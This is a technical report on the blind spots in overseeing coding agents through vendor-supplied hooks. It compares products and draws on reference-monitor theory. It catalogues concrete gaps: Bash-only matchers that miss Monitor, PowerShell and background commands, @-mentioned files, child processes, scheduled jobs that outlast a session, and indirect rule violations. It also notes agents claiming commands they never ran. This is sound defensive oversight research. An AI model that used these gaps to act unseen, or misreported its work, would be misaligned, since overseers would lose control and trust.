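# Blind Spots in Overseeing AI Agents Through Vendor-Supplied Hooks

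## What hooks are and what complete oversight means

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model carries out a task through actions such as running commands, editing files or sending requests to other services. The model requests each action, and a second program, the agent runtime, carries it out. The company that makes the runtime is the agent's vendor. Many vendors let customers attach outside software to the runtime at fixed points called hooks, which notify the software of an action and in some cases let it stop the action. Companies use hooks to log what an agent does, enforce rules on it and send data to their security products.

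The vendor chooses where the hooks are, so a customer who relies on them for oversight needs to know whether they cover everything the agent does that matters. That depends on how an agent acts, what a hook reports, and what "everything" means.

### The agent loop

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a cycle of thought, action and observation. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The model receives the request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model's reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. For the shell tool, which runs typed commands, the main input is the text of a command. The runtime reads the request, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model works from. The model then uses that output to produce another request,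 and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent can get no further. Some tools come with the runtime. Others come from MCP servers, which are separate programs or services that connect to the agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

The model can act only through tool calls, so the natural time to check an action is between the request and its execution. But tool calls vary in how fully they describe the action. A request to edit a file names the file and gives the new text, which is nearly all there is to know, while a request to run a command hands the work to another program. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, illustrates the difference with a rule against uploading a copy of a sensitive file. The rule can track the copy if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but it can only approximate the same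 intent if the agent uses a general shell tool, because each event is then a command string.

### One call through a hook

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one of the more extensive sets of hooks, covering more than thirty kinds of event. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the example of a call checked by a rule that blocks destructive deletions. In the example, the model sends the runtime a command to delete a build folder.

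1. Event. Before running the command, Claude Code raises the event `PreToolUse` and prepares a description of the call.
2. Matcher. The matcher is the filter that selects which events a rule applies to. Here it names the shell tool, `Bash`, and the call is a `Bash` call, so the rule stays in play. A rule with no matcher applies to every occurrence of its event.
3. Condition. An optional second filter narrows the rule to commands that use `rm`, the Unix program for deleting files. Had the command been `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests, the process would have ended here and the customer's code would never have started.
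4. Handler. The handler is the code that runs when a hook fires, in this case a short script. It extracts the command from the description, searches the text for the form of `rm` that removes a whole folder without asking, finds it, and returns the answer "deny" with a reason.
5. Decision. Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model.

For a less destructive deletion, the script would have returned no decision, which leaves the call to Claude Code's ordinary permission checks rather than approving it. A handler can also approve a call, send it to a person, or rewrite its inputs before it runs. When several handlers match the same call, they run in parallel, and a denial overrides any other decision.

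Anthropic describes the second filter as "best-effort" and advises customers to use the permission system, a separate part of Claude Code, for any rule that must always hold. If the runtime cannot work out which commands a piece of shell text contains, it runs the handler anyway, which is safer than skipping it.

The handler receives a short message. Anthropic gives a complete sample for `npm test`. It contains identifiers for the session, the user's prompt and the tool call; the current folder; the location of the conversation transcript; the permission mode; and the names of the event and the tool. It also contains the inputs the model supplied: the command itself, a one-line description ("Run test suite"), a two-minute time limit, and an instruction not to run the command in the background.

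The message does not list the programs that the tests will start, the files they will change or the network addresses they will contact. It cannot, because the tests have not run yet and the project's own files, not the words `npm test`, determine what they will do. A handler can open the transcript for more context, but Anthropic warns that the runtime writes this file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing.

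Another event, `PostToolUse`, fires after a tool finishes successfully. Its handler receives the same inputs plus the tool's result, which for a shell command is mainly the text the command printed. That text is weak evidence of what the command did, because a program can change many files and print one line or nothing.

### How hooks spread

Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code in mid-2025. By the spring of 2026, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw also had hooks, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which described them as common to every major coding agent. The newsletter's author works for Zenity, which sells this kind of control, so that broader claim may be somewhat exaggerated, but the list names specific products. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues already treated hooks as one of four standard ways to extend an agent, alongside MCP tools, subagents (helper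 agents that the main agent starts) and skills.

Hooks were introduced partly because the earlier method, asking the user before each risky action, had failed. Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic's figures showing that users approved 93% of permission prompts and that experienced users let actions through automatically more than 40% of the time. A program can apply a rule repeatedly without fatigue.

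The products share a hook before an action and another after it, which has made common rules possible. The security company Sondera translated the tool names of four agents into common types so that one set of rules would work on all of them. But these rules still apply only to what each vendor's hooks deliver, and that differs between products.

### What lies below a tool call

Hooks are part of the agent's runtime, but most of the effects a security team worries about happen at a lower level, in the operating system, which has different terms for them.

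A process is a running program. It can start child processes, which can start their own, and a process together with all its descendants is a process tree. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls access to the hardware. An ordinary process must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a process and its children can access. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on a computer, such as process starts and file changes, and helps defenders respond to it.

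Running `npm test` is one tool call, but it starts a tree of processes that typically make thousands of system calls. The `PreToolUse` hook fires once, before the first system call.

Several research systems from late 2026 put the check at the lower level for this reason. *AgentBouncer* (2026) mediates system calls while a tool is running, so it can block one harmful operation inside a command and let the rest proceed. *Kairos* (2026) places a monitor on the host machine, at the layer where data enters and leaves an isolated environment. It contrasts this with hook-like designs, in which the monitor sits where the runtime dispatches tools and receives only the actions that an agent declares. The guarantee from a boundary monitor holds whichever tool the agent used, provided the isolation leaves no other channel out.

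### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The report presents a panel's findings on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The panel worried most about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at data beyond his clearance. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

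Anderson attached three requirements to any implementation, with a reason for each.

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the check, its results mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to verification.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, or that it is in fact always invoked.

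The second requirement matters most for hooks, and Anderson gives an example of a system that fails it. On the Honeywell 635 computer, the hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the supervisor, the central part of the GCOS III operating system. The supervisor acted on the program's behalf, and most of it ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the supervisor itself counts as the check, it failed the third requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

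In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the second requirement its familiar name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should be suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a sign of possible trouble, and the designer should show either that the design deals with the trouble or that it does not matter.

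Writers on agents now cite these standards often, but they tend to change the wording. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) cites Anderson's criterion as a check on every access, then describes its own mechanism as a check on every tool call. These are equivalent only if each tool call makes one access, which is roughly true of a file edit but false of a shell command. Resilient Cyber holds that a rule engine with explicit policies meets all three of Anderson's requirements. Such an engine may well be small and its decisions easy to audit, but whether it is always invoked depends on the path between the action and the engine. With hooks, that path runs through the vendor's runtime. By Anderson's reasoning, the runtime is then part of the security apparatus, as is any program that can act without triggering a hook. The system a hook handler depends on can therefore fail the size requirement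 even if the handler itself is only ten lines long.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends complete mediation beyond access to files and memory to every step of the agent's loop, with seven control points from forming a plan to writing the audit record. The design carries out its decisions through separate controls on network, identity, endpoint and data, so it does not rely on the loop alone. Tallam argues for the design's coverage from its structure but has not formally proved it.

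### The question stated exactly

Let E be the set of effects that matter: the files an agent changes, the secrets it reads, the connections it opens, the records it alters in remote services, and whatever else the customer has reason to care about. Let H be the set of effects that the hooks report. Oversight through hooks is complete if

E ⊆ H,

that is, if every effect in E also lies in H. H may contain any amount besides; reports of harmless events do not spoil completeness, though they may bury the useful ones. The blind spot is whatever belongs to E and not to H. Where the effects can be counted, coverage is the number of effects in both sets divided by the number in E.

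The customer decides what belongs in E, but what can belong in H depends largely on which hooks the vendor provides. An effect counts as reported only if the information that reaches the handler identifies it. Suppose a test run rewrites two files and contacts one server, and the customer cares about all three effects. If the hook delivers only the text `npm test`, it has reported the tool call but none of the three effects.

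The example separates claims that product descriptions and security reviews easily run together:

- *Hooks report every tool call.* This concerns the runtime alone. The vendor's documentation and a test of each tool can go a long way towards settling it, and known products already make exceptions.
- *Hooks report every effect that matters.* This is E ⊆ H. It takes in what happens after a command has started, including the work of child processes.
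- *Every harmful effect can be stopped.* This needs a check that acts in time and also recognises the harm.

The test run shows that the first claim does not establish the second. The second does not establish the third either, because a hook that fires after the fact can report a harmful effect perfectly without preventing it. Even a timely check can be wrong about what it receives. *Kairos* points out that whether an effect is authorised often depends on where the data came from and what the user intended, and that a monitor can only approximate the data's origin and cannot specify the user's intent in advance. Tallam adds that a sequence of actions can amount to data theft even when each action is permitted by itself.

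The third claim can hold even when the second fails. A handler that refuses every shell command prevents all the effects those commands would have had, without receiving a report of any effect. A sandbox that blocks network access prevents uploads whether or not any hook fires. These measures also block useful work, but for a customer who mainly wants to prevent harm, they may be more useful than a more complete log.

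E ⊆ H is also hard to prove, because a single unreported effect refutes it and no number of reported effects is enough to establish it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed the same difficulty in security generally. They wrote that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving it has been met requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

### Observing and blocking

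Whether a hook can block an action depends first on when it fires. A `PreToolUse` handler runs before the tool call, so it can stop the call. A `PostToolUse` handler can change the result that the model receives, but Anthropic notes that by then any file writes and network requests have already taken effect. `FileChanged` fires when a file on the customer's watch list changes on disk, whatever program made the change, so it can detect effects that no tool call described, but it cannot prevent the change because it fires afterward.

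Blocking delays the action until the handler answers, whereas a handler that only keeps a log can run in the background. A monitor that can only answer yes or no must also err in one direction when it is unsure, either refusing legitimate work or letting some attacks through. *Kairos* tries to reduce this tradeoff by holding an effect in a staging area and validating it before release, on the view that when violations are rare, this adds less overhead than blocking each proposal.

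Observing an action can be useful even without blocking it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "compromise recording" and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still take the papers, but the owner can see from the damage that they are gone and respond, for example by replacing a compromised military plan. They thought the method was of limited use in computers, because a skilled intruder can undo both the damage to a system and the system's internal records of it. The same objection applies to a log of an agent's actions if the agent, or a program it started, can alter the log.

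## Which agent actions reach a hook

Vendors document when their hooks fire, so a customer can work out much of H, the set of effects that the hooks report, before running any test. Because the documentation lists events rather than actions, a customer judging coverage has to start with the agent's actions and look for the event that accompanies each one.

### Building an inventory

The list of actions should come from the vendor's descriptions of tools and features, because the hook page may omit some actions. For example, by June 2026 OpenAI had published a list of features for Codex, its coding agent, that includes operating a browser inside the app, connectors to outside services, and scheduled automations. The table of tool names on the Codex hook page covers shell commands, file edits and MCP tools, but doesn't name any of those features. Somebody has to find out whether each feature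 makes a tool call and, if so, which kind.

The list also includes subagents, background commands, tools that run on the vendor's servers, and text that the runtime inserts into the conversation without a tool call. Whether a hook runs can also depend on where the agent runs. Claude Code fires the same events in the terminal, the desktop app and the cloud, but Anthropic notes that cloud sessions do not read the settings file in the user's home folder, so a hook that exists only in that file never runs in the cloud.

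Each action then gets one of four marks:

- *Hooked before*: a hook fires before the action and can stop it.
- *Hooked after*: a hook fires once the action is over.
- *Partly hooked*: a hook fires in some cases only, depending on the version, the type of command or the way the customer wrote the matcher.
- *Not hooked*: the vendor excludes the action.

An action missing from the documentation should count as unhooked until a test shows otherwise. The marks apply to tool calls, not to their effects. For example, "Hooked before" beside a shell command means that a handler receives the command's text in time to refuse it.

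The table applies the marks to six products. The Claude Code row uses Anthropic's reference, and the Codex row uses OpenAI's *Hooks*. Mistral's *Hooks* covers the company's coding agent, Vibe, and Docker's *Hooks* covers Docker Agent, which runs agents that customers define in a configuration file. The Copilot row combines GitHub's hooks reference with GitHub's *Use hooks*, which describes the toolkit for building software on Copilot and may not match the command-line product in every detail. The Cursor row relies on a third-party guide, Agentic Software Engineering, so it deserves less weight than the others. Each date refers to the version of the document described.

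| Product and document | Hooked before | Hooked after | Partly hooked | Not hooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic, 25 November 2026) | Every tool call but one kind, including MCP tools and subagents' calls | The same calls, with separate events for success and failure | Commands started by the `Monitor` tool, if the matcher names only `Bash` | `EndConversation` calls; files that a user mentions with @ (no tool call) |
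| OpenAI Codex (OpenAI, 26 May 2026) | Simple shell commands, file edits, MCP tools | The same calls, including commands that fail | Shell commands in general | Web search; other tools that are neither shell nor MCP |
| GitHub Copilot (GitHub, 25 June 2026; GitHub, July 2026) | Tool calls | Tool calls that succeed | Custom agents that carry their own hooks | Unknown |
| Cursor (Agentic Software Engineering, July 2026) | Prompts | Unknown | Shell commands and file edits, through events of their own | Unknown |
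| Mistral Vibe (Mistral, 1 December 2026) | Every tool call, including subagents' calls | Every call whose tool actually ran | Background commands, if the matcher names only `bash` | Unknown |
| Docker Agent (Docker, 3 July 2026) | Tool calls | Tool calls, whether they succeed or fail | Unknown | Unknown |

The vendors that document their exceptions in most detail have the most entries under "partly" and "not", so having few such entries is not evidence of better coverage.

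### Exceptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's general rule is that `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` fire on every tool call in the agent loop except calls to `EndConversation`. Judging by its name, that tool only ends a conversation, so the exception probably matters little for security. The same hooks fire when a subagent calls a tool, and the message to the handler includes the subagent's identifier and type, so a log can show which subagent made the call.

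The more important exceptions involve no tool call. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with the @ sign, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents into the prompt. No `PreToolUse` hook fires, even one written to check file reads. If the customer's list of effects includes the model receiving a secret, this is a blind spot, although a person started the action. Customers can prevent the insertion with a permission rule that denies reading the file's path, which also blocks @ mentions of it. From v2.1.299, they can instead switch off the insertion, so that the model receives only the path and has to use a tool to read the contents, which fires the hook.

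Either the model or the user can also invoke a skill. When the model does, it calls the `Skill` tool, and `PreToolUse` fires. When the user types the skill's name as a command, `PreToolUse` does not fire, and a customer who wants to check the command needs the `UserPromptExpansion` event. A typed command can do more than add instructions, because skills can contain shell commands that run when the skill's text expands into a prompt.

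`Monitor` is a second tool, besides `Bash`, with which the model can start shell commands. Since v2.1.314, a `PreToolUse` hook whose matcher names `Bash` also runs for these commands. In earlier versions it did not, so a customer who had written a rule for "shell commands" by naming `Bash` had a gap. Some unevenness remains:

- The hook can deny a `Monitor` command or refer it to a person, but Claude Code ignores an approval or a rewrite from it.
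- The hook does not run when `Monitor` watches a WebSocket, a kind of lasting network connection.
- A `PostToolUse` hook that names only `Bash` does not run for `Monitor` at all, so a log built on that event lacks these commands.

A matcher that names both tools avoids the problem, as does leaving the matcher out.

`PostToolUse` fires only when a tool call succeeds. A separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`, covers tools that start and then fail. A command can change files before it fails, so a log that records only `PostToolUse` events omits the command and whatever it changed. Calls that the runtime rejects as invalid, such as those with an input in the wrong form, fire neither `PreToolUse` nor `PostToolUseFailure`, but these calls never run. Before v2.1.319, if a user sent a message that cut the turn short while a tool was running, the hooks for the finished tool did not start. They now run,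 with a short time limit, unless the user cancels with the Escape key.

Anthropic advises enforcing hard rules through permissions because a hook's `if` condition, which limits the hook to particular commands, is only best-effort. The @ mentions are another reason to use permissions. A permission rule against reading a file covers both tool calls and @ mentions, while a `PreToolUse` hook covers only tool calls.

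### Codex: coverage that grew tool by tool

OpenAI added hooks to Codex in stages. GitClear's *Codex* (2026) reprints the release notes of 10 March 2026, which announce an experimental hooks engine with two events, one for the start of a session and one for when the agent stops. Neither event involved a tool call. *Codex CLI PreToolUse & PostToolUse Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` had arrived by the end of the month, in version 0.117.0, and fired before and after shell commands.

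On 3 April a user reported that Codex could change a file without firing any hook, because it edits files with a separate tool, `apply_patch`. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed this and, later in April, extended hooks to MCP tools in version 0.124. OpenAI made hooks generally available on 14 May and added more events in later releases. On 25 May, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) reported ten events, up from five in the April documentation.

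On its page of 26 May, OpenAI still describes `PreToolUse` as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do equivalent work through another supported tool. According to OpenAI, the hook intercepts only "simple" shell calls, because interception is incomplete for a newer mechanism that exchanges input and output with a running command. It also does not intercept web search or other tools that are neither shell nor MCP. The same limits apply to `PostToolUse`.

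This disclosure is useful mainly because it shows a general problem. If several tools can produce the same effect, a rule on one of them does not stop an agent from using another. A customer who wants to prevent the effect has to group the inventory by effect and check that every tool in the group is marked "hooked before". The limit on shell commands is also hard to record as a mark, because OpenAI does not define "simple" and a customer cannot tell from the page whether a given command will reach the handler.

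serpro69's *ADR 0005*, a decision record for a tool that works with both Claude Code and Codex, shows how one developer dealt with the gap. The developer wanted to keep agents away from certain files. On Claude Code, hooks could check every relevant tool. On Codex, as of 26 April 2026, they could not intercept file reads or web search. The project kept hooks where Codex supported them and, for everything else, put instructions into the model's context at the start of each session. It documented the difference for its users and declined to build a workaround that Codex would soon make unnecessary. serpro69 acknowledges that a determined model, or hostile text that the model reads, can get past such instructions. The record calls the shell hook "the hard boundary", however, and OpenAI's account of incomplete shell interception makes that too strong.

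OpenAI has since moved its documentation and changed several things that the May page described. In May, Codex skipped any handler set to run in the background and ran only handlers that were shell commands. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that this version, released on 17 August, supports background handlers and lets a hook call an MCP tool directly. Background handlers can record an action but cannot block it, so a rule can no longer stop actions once a customer switches it to run in the background.

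Two more releases followed at the end of August. Vaughan (2026) describes them in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* as closing the last gaps in the hook architecture. The first added an event for turns that the user interrupts, but it fires only for the main agent, not for subagents. The second lets an extension inspect or replace the result of an MCP call before the model receives it. The extension has to run inside the Codex process, so an ordinary external handler cannot use this event. Such a handler can still observe MCP results through `PostToolUse`, which already covered them according to OpenAI's May page.

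The "last gaps" in that article are between the phases of a turn, such as submitting a prompt, calling a tool or stopping. A product can have an event for every phase and still have tools that trigger none of them. Neither article on the August releases reports a change to the limits on shell commands and web search, so a customer should assume both limits still apply until a test shows otherwise.

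Secondary guides can also mislead more directly. On 17 May, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *Codex CLI Hooks* that in Codex "every shell command, file edit, and MCP tool call can be inspected". OpenAI's page contradicted this for shell commands nine days later, and serpro69 had already quoted OpenAI's "guardrail" warning in April. Such guides can help date a change, but an inventory should base its marks on the vendor's documentation.

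### Similar events with different coverage

Hugging Face's *Context Course documentation* teaches one model for four agents, in which hooks run before and after each tool call and at the start and end of a session. It notes that each platform has a few gaps or extra events. Some of these differences affect what a log contains.

The tools differ most clearly in when they fire the event after a tool call. Claude Code and Copilot's toolkit fire it only when the tool succeeds, while Docker Agent fires it whether the tool succeeds or fails. Codex fires it for shell commands that end with an error code. Vibe fires it whenever the tool ran, and counts a shell command that ends with an error code as a success. A failed test run would therefore appear in a `PostToolUse` log from Codex but not in one from Claude Code with the same settings. Anyone comparing the two logs could mistake this for a difference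 in what the agents did.

The order in which hooks run can also leave denied calls out of a log. Claude Code and Codex start all matching handlers together, but Vibe runs them one after another and skips the rest once one denies the call. If the logging hook comes after the blocking hook, it receives nothing about the denied attempt. A hook that runs after the tool call doesn't record the attempt either, because the tool never ran. Vibe also has an event that fires after each model response and lists all the tool calls in it, so a log built on that event includes attempts that a later hook denies.

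In both Claude Code and Codex, `PermissionRequest` fires only when the runtime is about to ask for approval, so it misses calls that need none. In Claude Code, it also does not fire for network requests from sandboxed commands. A customer who logs this event gets a record of approval requests, which may be a small part of what the agent did.

Docker lists 26 events and marks ten as able to block. One of the ten, `post_tool_use`, fires too late to prevent the tool call's effects, as does its counterpart in Claude Code. Docker also has separate events for ordinary user messages, messages that redirect the agent mid-task, and queued follow-ups, so a rule meant for everything users type should cover all three.

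Hooks may also belong to different layers when one product runs another. OpenClaw, which can run Codex inside it, describes three layers in that arrangement: its own plugin hooks, an adapter for its tools, and Codex's native hooks. It adds its own Codex settings to each conversation for four events, and does not use the customer's Codex hook files to route plugin behaviour. The inventory for Codex alone therefore does not show what a customer of the combined product will receive. Similarly, a Copilot customer can write hooks into the definition of a custom agent, but GitHub does not run them if the definition is remote or the organisation hosts it.

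### Matchers that miss a tool

A matcher selects tools by name. If a vendor gives similar work to a second tool with a different name, a hook matched only to the first name will not run when the agent uses the second tool. The hook's configuration is still valid, and usually nothing warns the customer.

According to Mistral's documentation, ordinary shell commands in Vibe go through a tool with the short name `bash`, while commands that the agent starts in the background go through `process_start`. Mistral advises customers to match both names in any rule that guards the shell, but its first example of a hook, which is meant to reject dangerous shell commands, matches only `bash`. A customer who copies the example without reading the later advice will have a rule that misses background commands.

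In Claude Code, the same problem can occur on some computers and not others. PowerShell, the Windows command shell, is a separate tool, and where it is available on Windows the model treats it as the main shell. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program that supplies a Unix-style shell, Claude Code has no `Bash` tool. The earlier rule against destructive deletions names only `Bash`, so it would never fire there. A company could test the rule on a Mac, install it everywhere and have no protection on some of its computers. Anthropic recommends naming both tools.

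MCP tool names combine the server's name and the tool's name, which makes two more mistakes possible. A matcher that consists only of the server's prefix matches nothing, because Claude Code compares it with the whole name; it needs a wildcard at the end to cover all the server's tools. And if a plugin supplies the server, the plugin's name becomes part of the tool's name, so a rule written for the plain server name no longer applies. The name also doesn't reliably show where a server came from. Since v2.1.274, Claude Code has reported the source of the server's definition in a separate field, and Anthropic advises customers to base trust decisions on that field.

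A handler can fail in a similar way after the matcher has worked. On Windows, Claude Code delivers file paths with backslashes, so a script that looks for a folder name between forward slashes will find no match and let the call through. Anthropic advises converting the separators before comparing paths.

Rules copied from one product to another are especially prone to these errors. *Codex `apply_patch` is a Shell-Mediated Tool, Not a Direct Tool* (brandonwie, 2026) describes a plan to copy a hook from Claude Code to Codex unchanged. The hook's matcher named four file-editing tools, none of which Codex had. OpenAI's page from later that month lists `Edit` and `Write` as alternative names for `apply_patch`, so part of such a matcher would now work. The script might still fail, because Codex sends the edit as patch text in a field called `command`, and a script written for Claude Code expects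 a file path. Vibe does not run hooks from plugins written for Claude Code and reports them as unsupported. This is less convenient for the customer, but it makes the failure visible.

The simplest protection for a log is to omit the matcher and let the handler sort the events, though the handler then runs on every call. For a blocking rule, the handler can also check each tool name against a list of known tools and report or refuse any that isn't on it. The customer then learns that a tool has been renamed from the alert or refusal.

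### Tools that arrive before their hooks

Leaving out the matcher does not help if a tool fires no event. File edits in Codex fired none until April 2026. In *Default function tools into tool hooks*, a later change to the Codex code, an OpenAI developer explained that such gaps arose because each local tool's code had to connect itself to the hooks (abhinav-oai, 2026). Developers adding a tool had to remember this step, and the tool still worked if they forgot it.

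The change, which OpenAI accepted on 23 May, reversed the default. An ordinary local tool now gets both hooks automatically, with a message built from its name and inputs, and a handler can block the tool or rewrite its inputs. Exceptions must be explicit. The change exempts, "for now", two local tools that deal with work already under way. It also still excludes hosted tools, which run on the vendor's side.

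A developer who forgets about hooks under the new default will therefore ship a tool that has them. The remaining gaps are deliberate, and customers can see them in the code. OpenAI's page of 26 May, three days after the change, still excluded all tools except shell, file edits and MCP. The change may not have reached a release by then, or the page may have been out of date. Either possibility is a reason to record the product version as well as the document date beside each mark.

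Closing this gap nearly caused a matcher error. Under the new default, hooks would have received the name `spawn_agent` for the tool that starts a subagent, but existing configurations might use the name `Agent`. A follow-up change made the matcher accept both names.

Claude Code's `Monitor` tool is a milder case of the same problem. A hook without a matcher would have covered it like any other tool call, but before v2.1.314, rules that named `Bash` did not apply to the commands `Monitor` ran. For customers with such rules, it was in practice as if the tool had shipped without a hook.

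Frequent releases make these gaps hard to follow from documents alone. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.169.1 on 18 November 2026. Codex was at 0.114.0 on 10 March, so the middle number rose by 55 in 36 weeks, about once every four or five days. Any of those versions could have added a tool, renamed one, or extended a hook to a tool it had not covered, and a customer relying on the May page would have no record of the change.

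## What a command does after the hook has run

Even if a customer finishes the inventory and can mark every shell command "hooked before", the hook runs only before the command starts. Once a handler allows the command, the runtime passes the text to a shell, which starts other programs, and the hook plays no part in what those programs do.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) calls this the "semantic-runtime observability gap". An agent's trace contains what some component reported, while the operating system's record contains what the machine did. A log may also list a command that never ran. In Claude Code, for example, a logging handler can record a call that another handler denies. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can claim to have run a command without running it. A hook log is useful against that error, since a claim without a tool call fires no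 hook.

### One test run in two records

`npm test` is a good example because nothing about it is suspicious. The table shows what two kinds of record might contain for one run in a medium-sized web project. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Record | Entries for one test run (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hook log | 1 event, with the command `npm test` |
| Operating system: processes | 46 program starts, in a tree five levels deep |
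| Operating system: files | 9,400 files opened for reading, 31 written, 12 deleted |
| Operating system: network | 3 connections to a test database on the same machine, 1 to an outside server |

All of this could be routine. Test tools often start several workers to save time, and some tests need a temporary database or create files that they later delete. The outside connection might be a download or a usage report from one of the project's libraries. But a security team cannot tell from the hook log which server was contacted or which 31 files changed. If the customer also logs the event after the call, the log will include the printed summary, which normally lists passed and failed tests but no connections.

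The entry would also be the same if the project's tests changed completely. This matters because agents run tests repeatedly. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded Claude Code on 144 runs of software-repair tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent issued the same test command at least three times in succession, and in one case 56 times. A hook log of such a session can contain dozens of identical lines, although the agent may have edited the code under test between them.

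Someone still has to match the two records. Wong and Chen describe a main agent that asks a subagent to diagnose failed tests. An observer inside the agent software can record the delegation, the tool call and the result. An observer in the operating system can record the processes, files and connections, but a process number does not identify the agent that requested the work. Matching by time is unreliable when several subagents are active at once. Wong and Chen therefore link a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. In their tests, this method correctly made no link when several processes fitted, but it could still pick the wrong process when the right one was missing from the record.

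### Child processes

The operating system can report each program start together with the parent process, so the machine that ran the command can keep a record of the whole process tree if something collects these reports at the time. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) found that a typical run of the text-search program `grep` lasted 2.9 milliseconds. Hong traced kernel events because periodic readings miss programs that short.

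Hong ran ten agent frameworks on the same eleven coding tasks and counted program starts. The median per tool call was 117.2 in MetaGPT, 51.6 in SWE-agent, 15.2 in Smolagents, 10.7 in AutoGen and 3.0 in CAMEL. Over a whole run, SWE-agent started a median of 724.5 child processes. One tool call can therefore start three programs or more than a hundred, depending on how the framework carries it out. Knowing both the framework and the task still doesn't give a good estimate of the process count, because together they left 63% of the variation unexplained.

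These are open-source frameworks, not the commercial products in the previous section's table, but the Claude Code measurements show a similar pattern. Shell commands took 80.6% of tool time with Haiku and 98.8% with GLM. The agent program used a steady 185 megabytes or so of memory, and *AgentCgroup* attributes almost all the variation above that to processes started by tool calls. In a smaller case study, *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) monitored six Claude Code subagents working on one software project and reported 3,153 events, even after merging related ones.

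These figures show that a large part of a coding agent's work happens below the tool call, so a customer needs some reason to believe that the effects of interest don't also happen there. The figures don't measure coverage, since a run could start 700 processes that only read source code.

### Code written in one step and run in a later one

Coding agents often write a program and then run it, and both steps may fire a hook. If the agent writes the program with a file-editing tool, the event for the edit includes the program's text, but the event for the later command includes little more than the program's name. To know what the command will run, a handler has to remember the edit or open the file before the command runs. If a shell command generated the file, the text may appear only in the file itself, and another program may have changed it since.

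Data from the operating system can help show what a command does after the hook has run. *Agent-Warden*, a monitoring system from September 2026, follows a file from the process that wrote it to a process that later reads it. It also keeps short-lived child processes linked to their parent, so the connection isn't lost when a process exits.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much this indirection matters. They took 38 rules from the instruction files that software projects write for agents, such as a rule to run the tests before committing a change. For each rule they had an agent generate two recorded runs that obeyed it and three that broke it. One of the three broke the rule in a direct tool call, and the other two did so inside a program that a command started. They then applied several kinds of check to the same runs:

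- Three checks on tool calls each detected between 34% and 40% of the violations. One was pattern matching of the sort that customers write for hooks, one was an AI model that judged each call, and one tracked the flow of data between tools.
- A monitor in the kernel detected 77.2%. Many of its misses came from rules that were too narrow, and one round of revision raised the figure to 94.7%.

The tool-call checks detected direct violations about as well as the kernel monitor did, but they missed almost all of those in which a harmless-looking command had a prohibited effect. Two thirds of the violations were designed to be indirect, so the percentages do not estimate how often a hook would miss a violation in ordinary use.

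### Work that outlasts the session

Some commands start programs that should keep running, such as a local web server for testing a site. The tool call can end while the program continues. The hook log then records the program's start but not its end, and an overseer has to check the operating system's list of running processes to see whether it is still active.

A message that a task has stopped does not always mean that the command has stopped running. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper, a small program around the one that does the work. Stopping the task may then end the wrapper but leave the other program running. They report that Codex stops tasks precisely, so the problem does not affect all three products. They have notified the vendors.

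Work can also begin after the session has ended. A user might ask an agent to set up a nightly clean-up job, which the operating system's scheduler then starts. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that such a job belongs to the scheduler's process tree, not the agent's. Software that watches only the agent and its descendants will therefore miss it, as the hooks do. The hook log may contain the step that set up the job, and the machine can record its later runs, but nothing connects these records, and they are hours apart, so they can't be matched by time. To connect them, their system, also called AgentLoupe, labels the saved file, and a process that opens the file takes on the label. They have not yet measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

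### MCP servers

A call to an MCP server usually fires a hook. According to OpenAI, the handler in Codex receives all the call's arguments beforehand and the server's result afterwards. In between, the server does its own work. For example, a call that creates a support ticket might write to a database, send e-mails and contact another service, but return only the ticket's number. A server can also act when no call is in progress.

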